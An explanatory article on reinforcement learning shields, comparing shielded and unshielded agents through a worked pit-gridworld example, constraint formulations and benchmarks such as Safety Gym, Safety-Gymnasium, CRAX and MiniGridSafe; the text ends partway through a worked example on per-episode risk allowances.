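# Comparing shielded and unshielded reinforcement learning agents on standard benchmark tasks

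## What is a shielded agent, and what is it compared with?

Shielding is a technique for making reinforcement learning safer. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some mistakes, such as a drone hitting a building, are unacceptable even once. A shield is a separate component that blocks or changes the agent's unsafe actions before they take effect. Control engineers call much the same thing run-time assurance or a safety filter. Researchers who propose a shield usually train two agents on the same task, one with the shield and one without, and compare how often each breaks the safety rule and how quickly each learns.

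### A grid with a pit

A toy task can show all the parts. A robot on a floor of nine tiles has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and there is a pit between the two corners.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | |
| **2** | | | |
| **1** | start | pit | goal |

At each step the robot tries to move up, down, left or right. With probability 0.9 it moves as intended, or stays put if a wall is in the way. The floor slopes towards row 1, so with probability 0.1 the robot instead slides one tile down, or stays put if it is already on row 1.

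The tile the robot occupies is the *state*, and the four moves are its *actions*. The *rewards* are −1 for every move and +10 for reaching the goal. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends at the goal or in the pit. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. During *training* the agent tries actions, some of them at random, and revises its policy. During *testing* the experimenter freezes the policy and measures how well it performs.

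The two policies that matter here are a short route and a long route. The short route goes up one tile, along row 2 and down to the goal. It crosses B2, directly above the pit, where every move has at least a one in ten chance of ending in a fall, so the robot falls in 10% of episodes. The long route runs along row 3. A slide from B3 only takes the robot to B2, and it has to slide a second time to fall, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of episodes. Counting the moves wasted by slides, the short route takes 4.2 moves on average and the long route takes 6.6. Even with its greater risk of falling, the short route has the higher expected return, 4.75 compared with 3.32.

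Mathematically the grid is a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

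$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The figures for the grid use $\gamma=1$, a plain sum.

A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, which the task emits when something unsafe happens. If $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost under policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the cost limit, the problem becomes

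$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

Altman's 1999 book gives the standard treatment of the constrained Markov decision process, and recent work such as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this framework. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making it the main formalism for research on safe exploration. If a fall in the grid costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is the chance of a fall per episode, which is 0.10 on the short route and 0.01 on the long one.

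### How to build a shield

A shield needs a model of the task and a safety requirement, here "do not fall into the pit". The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In the arcade game Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze as the player collects dots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) left the dots out of the model and kept the positions, which reduced one maze from roughly 10^50 states to 10^12.

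The next step is to work out, for each state and action, the lowest achievable probability of a later violation. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the risk of the action. Leaving aside any limit on the number of steps, it is

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\min_a \text{risk}(s,a),$$

with $V=1$ in the pit and $V=0$ at the goal. Software solves these equations by repeated updating, but the grid is small enough to do by hand:

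1. In column A the lowest achievable risk is zero, because the robot could stay there for ever. In column C it is zero too, because the robot can walk down to the goal.
2. From B2, moving right reaches C2 with probability 0.9 and the pit with probability 0.1. The risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, and no other move from B2 does better.
3. From B3, moving right reaches C3, or slides to B2. The risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01.
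4. From A2, moving right reaches B2, or slides back to A1. The risk is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09.

The last figure is slightly below the 10% risk for a robot that keeps trying the short route. This is because the calculation assumes the most cautious behaviour possible after a slide back to A1, where the robot could abandon that route. The remaining entries are calculated in the same way.

| Tile | Up | Right | Down | Left |
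|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.109 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B3 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Finally, the designer picks a *risk threshold*, the highest risk at which the shield allows an action. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks moving right from A2 but allows it from A3, which closes the short route and leaves the long one open.

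A shield can use this table of risks either before or after the agent chooses an action. Suppose the robot is on A2. A *pre-shield* limits the agent's options to {up, down, left} before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose from all four actions, then checks the choice. If the agent chooses up, the shield allows it. If the agent chooses right, the shield carries out another action instead, such as up. Pranger and Könighofer leave the replacement to the user, who might choose a fixed action such as braking, the safest action in that state, or the safe action that the agent values most; this choice can affect learning. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) turns a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged.

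A robot on the long route can slide onto tile B2 by accident, and every action there has a risk above 0.05. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the least risky actions, which here are left and right. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows actions within a small margin of the safest. Jansen and colleagues made the threshold relative, so that at least one action is always allowed. Their shield allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest action in that state. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. But where the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that has some. On this grid, the robot would therefore never leave column A.

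The same happens under a requirement of absolute safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) computed shields of that kind by treating the environment as an opponent in a game that can choose any outcome the model permits. The calculation works backwards from the unsafe states, adding every state from which the opponent can force a violation. The remaining states form the *safe set*, where the agent can always stay safe if it chooses the right actions. On the grid, the opponent can force a fall from B2 and B3, so the safe set consists of columns A and C, with no safe way between them.

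In other tasks, the agent gives up little for an absolute guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. The valve, once open, has to stay open for three seconds and may let in two litres a second. Their shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, some time before the tank would overflow.

An agent's total risk can exceed the shield's risk threshold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four steps in a row. At each step, action A is harmless and action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The total risk is required to be at most 0.1. The shield allows B at every step, because the agent could still choose A from then on. An agent that takes B all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster. Könighofer and colleagues accept this, arguing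 that rules that count past risks tend to be over-cautious and hard to compute.

Heck and colleagues showed that even a more sophisticated rule cannot fully avoid this difficulty. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with one harmless and one fatal action, and the total risk must be at most 0.5. An agent meets this requirement if it takes the fatal action in at most one room. But a shield observes only the room the agent is in. To stop an agent that would take the fatal action in both rooms, the shield has to block that action in at least one of them, where it would also block an agent that takes the fatal action only there and is therefore within the limit. A risk threshold is therefore best read as a limit on each decision, with the risk over a whole episode measured separately.

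### The unshielded agents

"Unshielded" covers three quite different agents, and a comparison can come out differently depending on which one the researchers chose.

The *plain agent* learns only from the task reward. On the grid, it learns to take the short route and falls in one in ten episodes, because the rewards make falling no worse than failing to arrive.

The *penalised agent* loses extra reward for every violation, and the size of the penalty determines which route is worth more. At 10 points per fall, the short route is still worth more (3.75 against 3.22), but at 20 points the long route is (3.12 against 2.75). The switch comes at about 16 points, which a designer could not easily guess without already knowing the floor.

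The *constrained agent* maximises reward while keeping its average cost under the limit $d$. A common method, the Lagrangian one, solves

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big],$$

where the multiplier λ is in effect a penalty that the algorithm tunes for itself. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating λ, which, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit and to fall when it does not. With a limit of 0.05 on the grid, the solution has λ at about 16, the price at which the two routes tie. The best policy then mixes them: short in four episodes out of nine, long in the other five, for an average of exactly 0.05 falls per episode.

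| Agent, after perfect training | Route | Falls per 100 episodes | Expected task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | short | 10 | 4.75 |
| Penalised, 10 points per fall | short | 10 | 4.75 |
| Penalised, 20 points per fall | long | 1 | 3.32 |
| Constrained, limit 0.05 | mixed | 5 | 3.96 |
| Shielded, threshold 0.05 | long | 1 | 3.32 |

The constrained and shielded agents both use the value 0.05 but behave differently, because the constrained agent applies it to an average over episodes and the shielded agent applies it to each action.

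The table also describes the agents as they are after training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that penalised and constrained agents need no model of the task because they learn about danger from experience, but they can be unsafe during training, especially at the start. On the grid, such an agent learns about the pit by falling into it. The shielded agent has that knowledge from the first step because someone wrote it into the model.

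So the shielded and unshielded agents in a comparison rarely start with the same information, and the shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of the information it is given. If the floor actually made the agent slide three times in ten, the long route would end in the pit in 9% of episodes, but a shield using the old model would still calculate the risk as 1%.

### Where shielding comes from, and the two claims for it

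The idea of a shield began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits too complex to verify in full. One example was a traffic light controller that must never show green to both roads. The shield corrects the controller's output when it breaks a rule and otherwise leaves it alone. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in a 2017 preprint, published in 2018, and Jansen and colleagues added risk thresholds the same year.

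Since then, researchers have claimed that a shielded agent commits fewer violations, both during and after training, and that it learns faster. The usual explanation for the faster learning is that the shield keeps the agent out of unsafe states, so the agent spends more of its experience in useful ones and fewer of its episodes end early in an accident.

In an early experiment on a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs, Alshiekh and colleagues compared a shielded agent with two unshielded ones, one of which received large penalties for unsafe actions. Only the unshielded agents ever had negative rewards. The shielded agent learned faster, and the heavily penalised agent never reached the top score. On the smallest Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues' agent won 84% of its games during 300 episodes of training with a shield and 4% without one. The agent lost 500 points when a ghost caught it, so the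 unshielded agent was also a penalised one.

If the model is right and the experimenter counts the same events that the shield blocks, a shielded agent will commit fewer violations almost by construction. But nothing in the definition of a shield implies that the agent will learn faster. In the video game *Seaquest*, Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielding left the agent's performance unchanged, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists slower learning as a possible drawback, since visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task.

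## Which tasks are used as benchmarks?

A benchmark is a task that many researchers share to compare their methods under the same conditions. Most experiments on shields and constrained agents use one of three families of task: gridworlds and small games, simple mechanical systems such as a pendulum, and robots in a physics simulator. The families differ in difficulty and in what they provide. Most benchmarks include either the model of the task needed to build a shield or the cost signal needed to train a constrained agent, but not both.

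### Gridworlds and small games

In a gridworld, the agent moves from tile to tile towards a goal, and some tiles or characters are dangerous. Researchers still use very small grids. In 2026, Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery 5×3 corridor with a pit, and on two drone delivery tasks of 13×8 and 21×15 tiles. The drone has to avoid fixed obstacles and can crash into other drones in one zone. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Pac-Man, a gridworld called Color Bomb and a media-streaming task.

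Pranger and Könighofer built MiniGridSafe, a suite of gridworlds made for shielding, on the popular MiniGrid library. They added slippery tiles, "sticky" actions that the agent may repeat by accident, and characters that follow a script, such as walking to a certain tile or following the agent. They demonstrate the suite on two tasks. In one, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, with a one in ten chance of slipping north or south on a tilted tile. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for touching the lava. In the other, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding a character on patrol. The rewards are the same, except that the agent also loses 0.01 for every step.

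These grid tasks have exact rules and a finite number of states, so software can calculate the risk of every action, as in the grid with the pit. They often lack a separate cost signal because the reward already reflects the danger, but a researcher can easily add one by assigning a cost of 1 to each fall or capture. They leave out much of what makes a real robot hard to control, including momentum and continuous movement.

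### Pendulums, quadrotors and spacecraft

The second family consists of mechanical systems with short equations of motion. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses a pendulum and two versions of a spacecraft docking task.

In the pendulum task, the agent applies a turning force to keep the pendulum upright. A tilt of more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees) from vertical is a violation and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode lasts 200 steps, or ten seconds of simulated time. The task comes with a ready-made shield, which checks each action as follows:

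1. It simulates the action for one step. If the pendulum would tilt too far, the shield blocks the action.
2. If not, it simulates up to 100 further steps in which a simple backup controller pushes the pendulum towards the upright position.
3. If the pendulum stays within the permitted range, the shield allows the action. If it does not, the backup controller acts in the agent's place.

The third step is a practical test of whether the agent would still be in the safe set. It requires the equations of motion and a working backup controller, but nobody has to calculate the set beforehand.

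In the docking task, the agent steers a small spacecraft towards another one, starting at rest from 100 to 150 metres away. It docks if it comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, and crashes if it arrives faster. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer:

$$v \le 0.2 + 0.002054\,d,$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $d$ the distance in metres. At 100 metres the limit is about 0.41 metres per second. At 20 metres it is 0.24, slightly above the speed that counts as a crash. On these figures, a spacecraft could obey the speed limit all the way in and still crash, so "unsafe" has two meanings within one task.

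Krasowski and colleagues compared several types of shield on a pendulum and a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The drone moves only in a vertical plane, and the agent uses two controls to keep it hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The six state variables are the drone's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its tilt, and its rate of turning. A violation occurs when the system leaves a permitted range of states. They calculated a safe set in advance and gave the same set to every shield, so that differences in the results would come from how the shields corrected actions.

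These tasks give shield designers nearly everything they need, and Hamilton and colleagues believed in 2022 that theirs were the only benchmark tasks to include a finished shield. But the tasks lack the obstacles, changing layouts and collisions between bodies that robots have to deal with.

### Simulated robots

The third family began with Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2019. It has three robots: Point, which can turn and drive; Car, which has two powered wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot can perform three tasks. In Goal, it moves to a series of target areas. In Button, it presses whichever button is highlighted. In Push, it pushes a box to a target.

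The floor contains things the robot should avoid. *Hazards* are circles it can drive through, *vases* are fragile objects, *pillars* are fixed obstacles, and *gremlins* are moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path. Eighteen of the environments have constraints. Nine easier ones have no unsafe elements, so researchers can use them to check that an agent can learn the task at all.

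Safety Gym returns a reward and a separate cost at every step. By default, the cost is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The suite doesn't specify a cost limit, because Ray and colleagues thought the system's designer should set it. It also doesn't supply a model from which to calculate a shield.

The software that connected Safety Gym to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, received no updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite without that software. It kept the three robots and three tasks, and added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", tasks for several agents at once, and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. Circle, which was only a debugging task in Safety Gym, rewards the robot for moving along a circle and now imposes a cost for crossing a wall. The Velocity tasks reward an agent for running faster but impose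 a cost for breaking a speed limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* also supplied a library of 16 algorithms, including several constrained agents.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reuses the navigation and speed-limit tasks and adds four more. A humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and incurs a cost when its centre of mass rises too high. A six-legged "spider" has to walk with certain feet off the ground. A two-legged walker has to step between patches of dangerous floor, and a robot arm has to reach a target without passing over hazards. All eight tasks have three levels of difficulty. The spider has to keep two feet up at the easiest level and four at the hardest. The speed limit falls from the speed an unconstrained agent reaches to half that speed.

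CRAX's main advantage is speed. Safety-Gymnasium simulates its robots on ordinary processors, apart from a few tasks with robotic hands, whereas CRAX runs thousands of copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor. In three tasks found in both suites, Safety-Gymnasium reached 3,000 to 20,000 simulation steps per second. CRAX reached about 340,000 in one task and about a million in the others, or 25 to 180 times as many. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks on one Nvidia H100 chip, and estimate that it would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium. But Safety-Gymnasium can be faster when fewer than a few hundred copies are running.

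Suites with cost signals also exist outside robotics. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) offers nine industrial planning tasks, such as scheduling power stations, blending fuels and managing a supply chain. The agent incurs a cost when, for instance, it exceeds storage capacity or switches a generator off too soon after starting it. Several of the tasks also correct the agent's decisions. If the agent orders a larger batch than the stock of raw materials allows, the task reduces the batch to a feasible size and adds a cost for the difference. This works much like a post-shield built into the task, so even an "unshielded" agent gets some protection.

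| Benchmark | What the agent does | What is unsafe | What it supplies | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGridSafe | Crosses a grid to a goal | Touching lava, meeting an adversary | An exact model, generated automatically | Continuous movement, large state spaces |
| Tasks of Hamilton and colleagues | Balances a pendulum, docks a spacecraft | Tilting too far, approaching too fast | Equations of motion, a ready-made shield | Obstacles, a separate cost signal |
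| Tasks of Krasowski and colleagues | Balances a pendulum, hovers a drone | Leaving the permitted states | Equations of motion, a calculated safe set | Obstacles, changing layouts |
| Safety Gym | Drives or walks to goals, presses buttons, pushes boxes | Entering hazards, touching objects | A cost signal | A shield model, a cost limit |
| Safety-Gymnasium | As above, plus running and circling | As above, plus speeding and crossing walls | A cost signal, constrained agents | A shield model |
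| CRAX | Navigates, walks, runs, reaches | Hazards, speed, height, foot contact | A cost signal, constrained agents, fast simulation | A shield model |
| SafeOR-Gym | Plans power, production and supply | Breaking capacity or operating limits | A cost signal, some automatic repair | A separate shield |

### Why shields and constrained agents rarely meet

In the table, researchers who work on shields tend to use tasks from the first two families, while those who work on constrained agents tend to use the third.

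In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues list 21 general-purpose methods that come with a proof of safety, including their own. Eight were tried on quadrotors, four on pendulums, four on cruise control for cars and three on gridworlds, with some methods counted more than once. Safety Gym does not appear in any of the entries. Ji and colleagues report results for constrained and unconstrained agents, but without a shield. Tomilin and colleagues likewise tested seven safe learning methods and left methods that use a model for future work.

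The cause is partly technical. A physics simulator is a kind of model that can predict what will happen after an action, but shielding also requires checking whether the agent could still stay safe afterwards, whatever disturbances the model permits. In a small grid, software can check this for every state. A continuous system has infinitely many states, and the calculation gets harder with every variable. One well-known method, Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability analysis, works backwards from the unsafe states, much as the game on the grid does. Krasowski and colleagues report that it becomes infeasible beyond about four variables. Their quadrotor has six and needed a different method. The humanoid in CRAX has 376 observation variables and 17 controls.

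A constrained agent avoids this calculation because it needs only a cost from the simulator after each step. A researcher can therefore move the agent to a new task by defining a cost, whereas a shield needs a new model and often a new safe set.

Some shields replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Ray and colleagues raised another difficulty for these shields, which is that the nearest action depends on how the task represents actions. Safety Gym scales every control to run from −1 to 1, so for the Point robot, a change of 0.2 in steering counts as much as a change of 0.2 in driving force, although one may matter far more for safety.

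### Bringing shields to more tasks

There are two ways to narrow the gap: make models easier to produce, or build shields that work on continuous systems.

Pranger and Könighofer took the first approach. Tempest, their earlier program for calculating shields, ran from the command line, and users had to convert its output into a format their learning software could read. Their new library, TempestPy, calculates shields in Python and works with Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning tasks. It calculates the risks from the user's model once, before training, and then wraps the task in a pre-shield or post-shield. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but a pre-shield needs one that accepts a list of allowed actions.

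For most tasks, the user still has to describe the relevant states and transitions in PRISM, a specialised modelling language, and write a function that matches each observation to a state in the model. If the task is continuous, this function has to divide positions and speeds into a limited number of intervals. With MiniGridSafe's own gridworlds, the user doesn't have to do either, since a single command generates the PRISM model from the task. The method doesn't yet extend to robots. TempestPy lists every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces, and automatic models for the robot simulator Isaac Lab are only planned.

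The second approach is to build shields directly for continuous states and actions. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) require a shield to be *realizable*, meaning that it can find a safe action in every state. Otherwise, the shield's rules might contradict each other in some state and forbid every action. They prove that they can check realizability even for shields with a memory, which can enforce rules about past behaviour, such as not going round in circles. They tested their shield on a navigation task and a task with several moving particles, and report that it kept the agents safe without lowering their success rate.

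Fifteen of the 21 methods that Krasowski and colleagues list work with continuous states and actions, and the earliest dates from 2014. Kim and colleagues describe their shield as the first designed specifically for safety in continuous state and action spaces, which is true only for a narrow meaning of "shield". Many of the fifteen are safety filters from control engineering. Some solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the closest safe action. Others look for a sequence of actions that would bring the system to a known safe region, and fall back on the previous plan if they can't find a new one. So the obstacle is more the effort of obtaining a suitable model or safe set for each continuous task than a lack of shields.

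### When the model matches the task too well

Pranger and Könighofer describe a task and the model generated from it as "aligned by construction". In the lava task, the shield therefore has access to the exact chance of slipping on every tile. A comparison on such a task measures the benefit of a perfect model, which no robot outside a simulator has, as well as the benefit of shielding.

Models written by hand can have the same advantage. In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor task, the shield assumes that disturbances stay within certain bounds, and the simulator draws them from within those bounds. Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results should still carry over to real systems, because engineers often use a simplified model with an added allowance for disturbances and can check that this allowance covers the behaviour they have recorded. That defence is reasonable, but the benchmark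 doesn't test what happens when the allowance is too small.

A model can also be deliberately more pessimistic than the task. In MiniGridSafe's patrol task, the other character follows a fixed route, but the shield is built on the assumption that it might do whatever is worst for the agent. The shield therefore stays valid if the route changes, but it may block some harmless actions.

A more demanding experiment would also test a shield whose model contains errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does something similar by comparing shields built on the true transition probabilities with those built on models learned from samples.

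### Similar names, different tasks

Scores from different suites may not be comparable, even when the tasks share a name. CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium both have tasks called Goal and Push for a robot called Point, but Tomilin and colleagues made the CRAX versions harder, with more goals and denser hazards inside a walled arena. They warn that the scores cannot be compared with published Safety-Gymnasium scores.

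Benchmarks can also differ in how they calculate costs. In Safety Gym's standard tasks, each step inside a hazard costs 1, however far inside the robot is. In CRAX, the cost inside a round hazard rises from zero at the edge to its maximum at the centre. A robot that repeatedly clips the edges would therefore reach the same cost limit of 25 much more slowly in CRAX than in Safety Gym.

The closest match between CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium is Ant Velocity, which has the same body and speed limit (2.62 metres per second) in both. Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian agent on each version. Both agents ended with a return of about 3,000 and a cost close to the limit, but the agent in CRAX levelled off after about 1 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The two simulators handle contact with the ground differently, and the two versions of the learning algorithm differ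 in details. Anyone who compared a shielded agent in one suite with an unshielded agent in the other could mistake this difference for an effect of the shield.

The pendulum task differs between studies. Krasowski and colleagues kept the reward of the original Gym task, where the best possible total is 0. Hamilton and colleagues added 5 points per step, which makes the best total 1,000, because their episodes end at a violation and an agent that receives only negative rewards might learn to fall over quickly to stop losing points. The agent's maximum action is 15 in Hamilton's version and 30 in Krasowski's, but the equations convert actions into motion differently. For a pendulum of unit mass and length, Hamilton's agent can push harder, with a maximum acceleration of 45 radians per second squared against 30.

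## Are both agents held to the same kind of safety requirement?

The two agents are often held to different requirements. Constrained agents usually keep their average cost under a limit, whereas shields usually limit the risk of each action. Two agents trained on the same task can therefore each meet their own requirement and still have different accident rates. On the grid with the pit, for example, both agents used a limit of 0.05, but the constrained agent fell five times as often as the shielded one.

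### Five kinds of requirement

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven numerical requirements, some of which differ only in detail. These requirements and the logical formulas that many shield designers use fall into five main kinds. In the table, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $U$ is the set of unsafe states, and an episode lasts $T$ steps.

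| Requirement | Formula | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t c_t\big]\le d$ | Most constrained agents |
| Every-episode limit | $P_\pi\big(\sum_t c_t\le d\big)=1$ | Agents that track a budget |
| Every-step limit | $P_\pi(c_t\le\xi)=1$ for every $t$ | Safety filters, planetary exploration |
| Probability bound | $P_\pi(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t)\le p$ | Collision avoidance |
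| Temporal-logic formula | $P_\pi(\varphi)\ge 1-p$ | Shields built from formal rules |

Published versions often discount later costs, which the table leaves out.

In the last row, $\varphi$ is a rule about the whole course of an episode. Linear temporal logic writes such rules with operators such as $\mathbf{G}$ ("at every step from now on") and $\mathbf{X}$ ("at the next step"). The traffic-light rule becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{green}_1\wedge\text{green}_2)$: at every step, the two lights are not both green. A rule can also involve memory. If each step lasts one second, the rule that a valve must stay open for three seconds is

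$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{opens}\rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{open}\big).$$

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that software can convert a safety rule of this kind into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the rule the agent has completed. Once the automaton's state is added to the task's state, any breach of the rule means entering an unsafe state. The temporal-logic formula then becomes a bound on the probability of entering an unsafe state in this larger task. This works even for a deadline, such as requiring a drone to reach its target within 30 minutes, because a drone that misses the deadline does so at a definite moment.

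A limit on an average cannot become a rule about single episodes in this way, because one episode may exceed the limit if enough others stay below it.

A safety requirement may or may not apply during training. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists 17 works in which the agent learns by acting in the task and has to meet a safety limit only on average. Only one of these guarantees safety during training, compared with nine of the ten listed works where the limit applies at every step. A constrained agent that breaks its limit early in training may therefore be behaving as its designers intended, whereas a shielded agent that does so has failed.

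### Which requirement implies which

An every-step limit of $\xi$ implies an every-episode limit of $T\xi$, since the costs cannot add up to more than that. An every-episode limit of $d$ implies an average limit of $d$, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. Neither implication holds in reverse.

To compare the average limit with the probability bound, let each step in an unsafe state cost 1, and let $N$ be the number of such steps in an episode. Then

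$$P(\text{ever unsafe})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[N]\;\le\;T\cdot P(\text{ever unsafe}).$$

An episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, which gives the left-hand inequality, and at most $T$, which gives the right-hand one. Wachi and colleagues use the left-hand inequality to show that a limit on the average number of unsafe steps is a "conservative approximation" of a probability bound. A policy that averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode must be safe in at least 95% of episodes, but a policy that is safe in 95% of episodes may average far more than 0.05 if the other episodes contain many unsafe steps.

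The probability and the average are equal when an episode can contain at most one unsafe step, as on the grid, where a fall ends the episode.

The numerical requirements are all equivalent when the allowed cost is zero. If the average cost is zero and costs cannot be negative, then almost every episode has zero cost, as does every step in it, and the agent never enters an unsafe state. A shield with an absolute guarantee and a correct model therefore meets all of the requirements. The differences between them matter when researchers tolerate some violations, as they do in most of the simulated robot tasks.

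### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose the limit on average cost is 25 per 1,000-step episode, and each unsafe step has a cost of 1. A *steady* policy takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode. An *erratic* policy is unsafe for all 1,000 steps in 2.5% of episodes and safe in the rest. Its average cost is 0.025 × 1,000 = 25, so both policies meet the limit.

| Requirement | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
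|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Cost of at most 25 in every episode | Passes | Fails |
| Unsafe in at most 5% of episodes | Fails (100%) | Passes (2.5%) |
| No unsafe steps at all | Fails | Fails |

The middle two rows rank the policies in opposite order, and which policy is safer depends on what the cost represents. If each unit is a small dose of radiation, the steady policy is safer, since no robot receives more than 25 doses. If entering the unsafe region even once destroys the robot, the erratic policy is safer, since it loses a robot in one episode out of forty, while the steady policy loses one in every episode.

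An average limit restricts the worst episodes a little. By Markov's inequality, if the limit is $d$, at most a fraction $d/k$ of episodes can have a cost of $k$ or more. With a limit of 25, at most 2.5% of episodes can have a cost of 1,000, and the erratic policy reaches exactly that bound. But the inequality doesn't restrict how many episodes have costs of 25 or less, so a policy can meet an average limit of 25 with a violation in every episode.

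### Risk per action and risk per episode

A shield with a risk threshold satisfies none of the five requirements automatically, because the threshold applies to one decision at a time. If an agent takes 100 separate risks of 1%, its chance of at least one accident is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

To keep the total at 1%, each of the 100 risks would have to be about 0.01%.

A shield can let such risks accumulate, as it does in the four-step example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. There the total risk may be at most 0.1, so the agent may take the risky action B only once and must otherwise take the harmless action A. Suppose the agent took B at the first step and survived. The review considers three ways for a shield to respond when the agent wants to take B again:

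- It can allow B, because an agent that chooses A from then on would face a risk of only 0.1.
- It can block B, because the agent has already used up the permitted risk.
- It can block B at every step, whatever the agent did before.

The review favours allowing B. Blocking B at every step would work here, but doing so in other tasks could leave the agent with no permitted action. The review argues that counting past risks punishes the agent for dangers it has already survived.

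That argument makes sense if the requirement limits only future risk at each step. An agent that has survived the first step faces a risk of only 0.1 if it takes B once more. But a constrained agent's cost covers the whole episode, including past risks that caused no harm. Comparing the two agents therefore requires a shield that also counts risk over the whole episode.

### Adding the remaining risk to the state

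Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by giving the agent a risk allowance and making it part of the state. They call the allowance a "safety level". It starts at the bound $p$ for the whole episode. Whenever the agent acts, it also decides how much allowance $q(s')$ it will have in each state $s'$ that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

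$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q(s),\qquad q(s')\ge V(s').$$

The left-hand condition requires that the average allowance after the action not exceed the allowance before it. The right-hand condition requires the allowance in each possible next state $s'$ to be at least $V(s')$, the lowest achievable risk from that state. Since $V=1$ in an unsafe state, the agent must reserve an allowance of 1 for every unsafe state its action might lead to.

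In the four-step example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with an allowance of 0.1.
2. If it takes A, nothing can go wrong, and it keeps the 0.1 for later.
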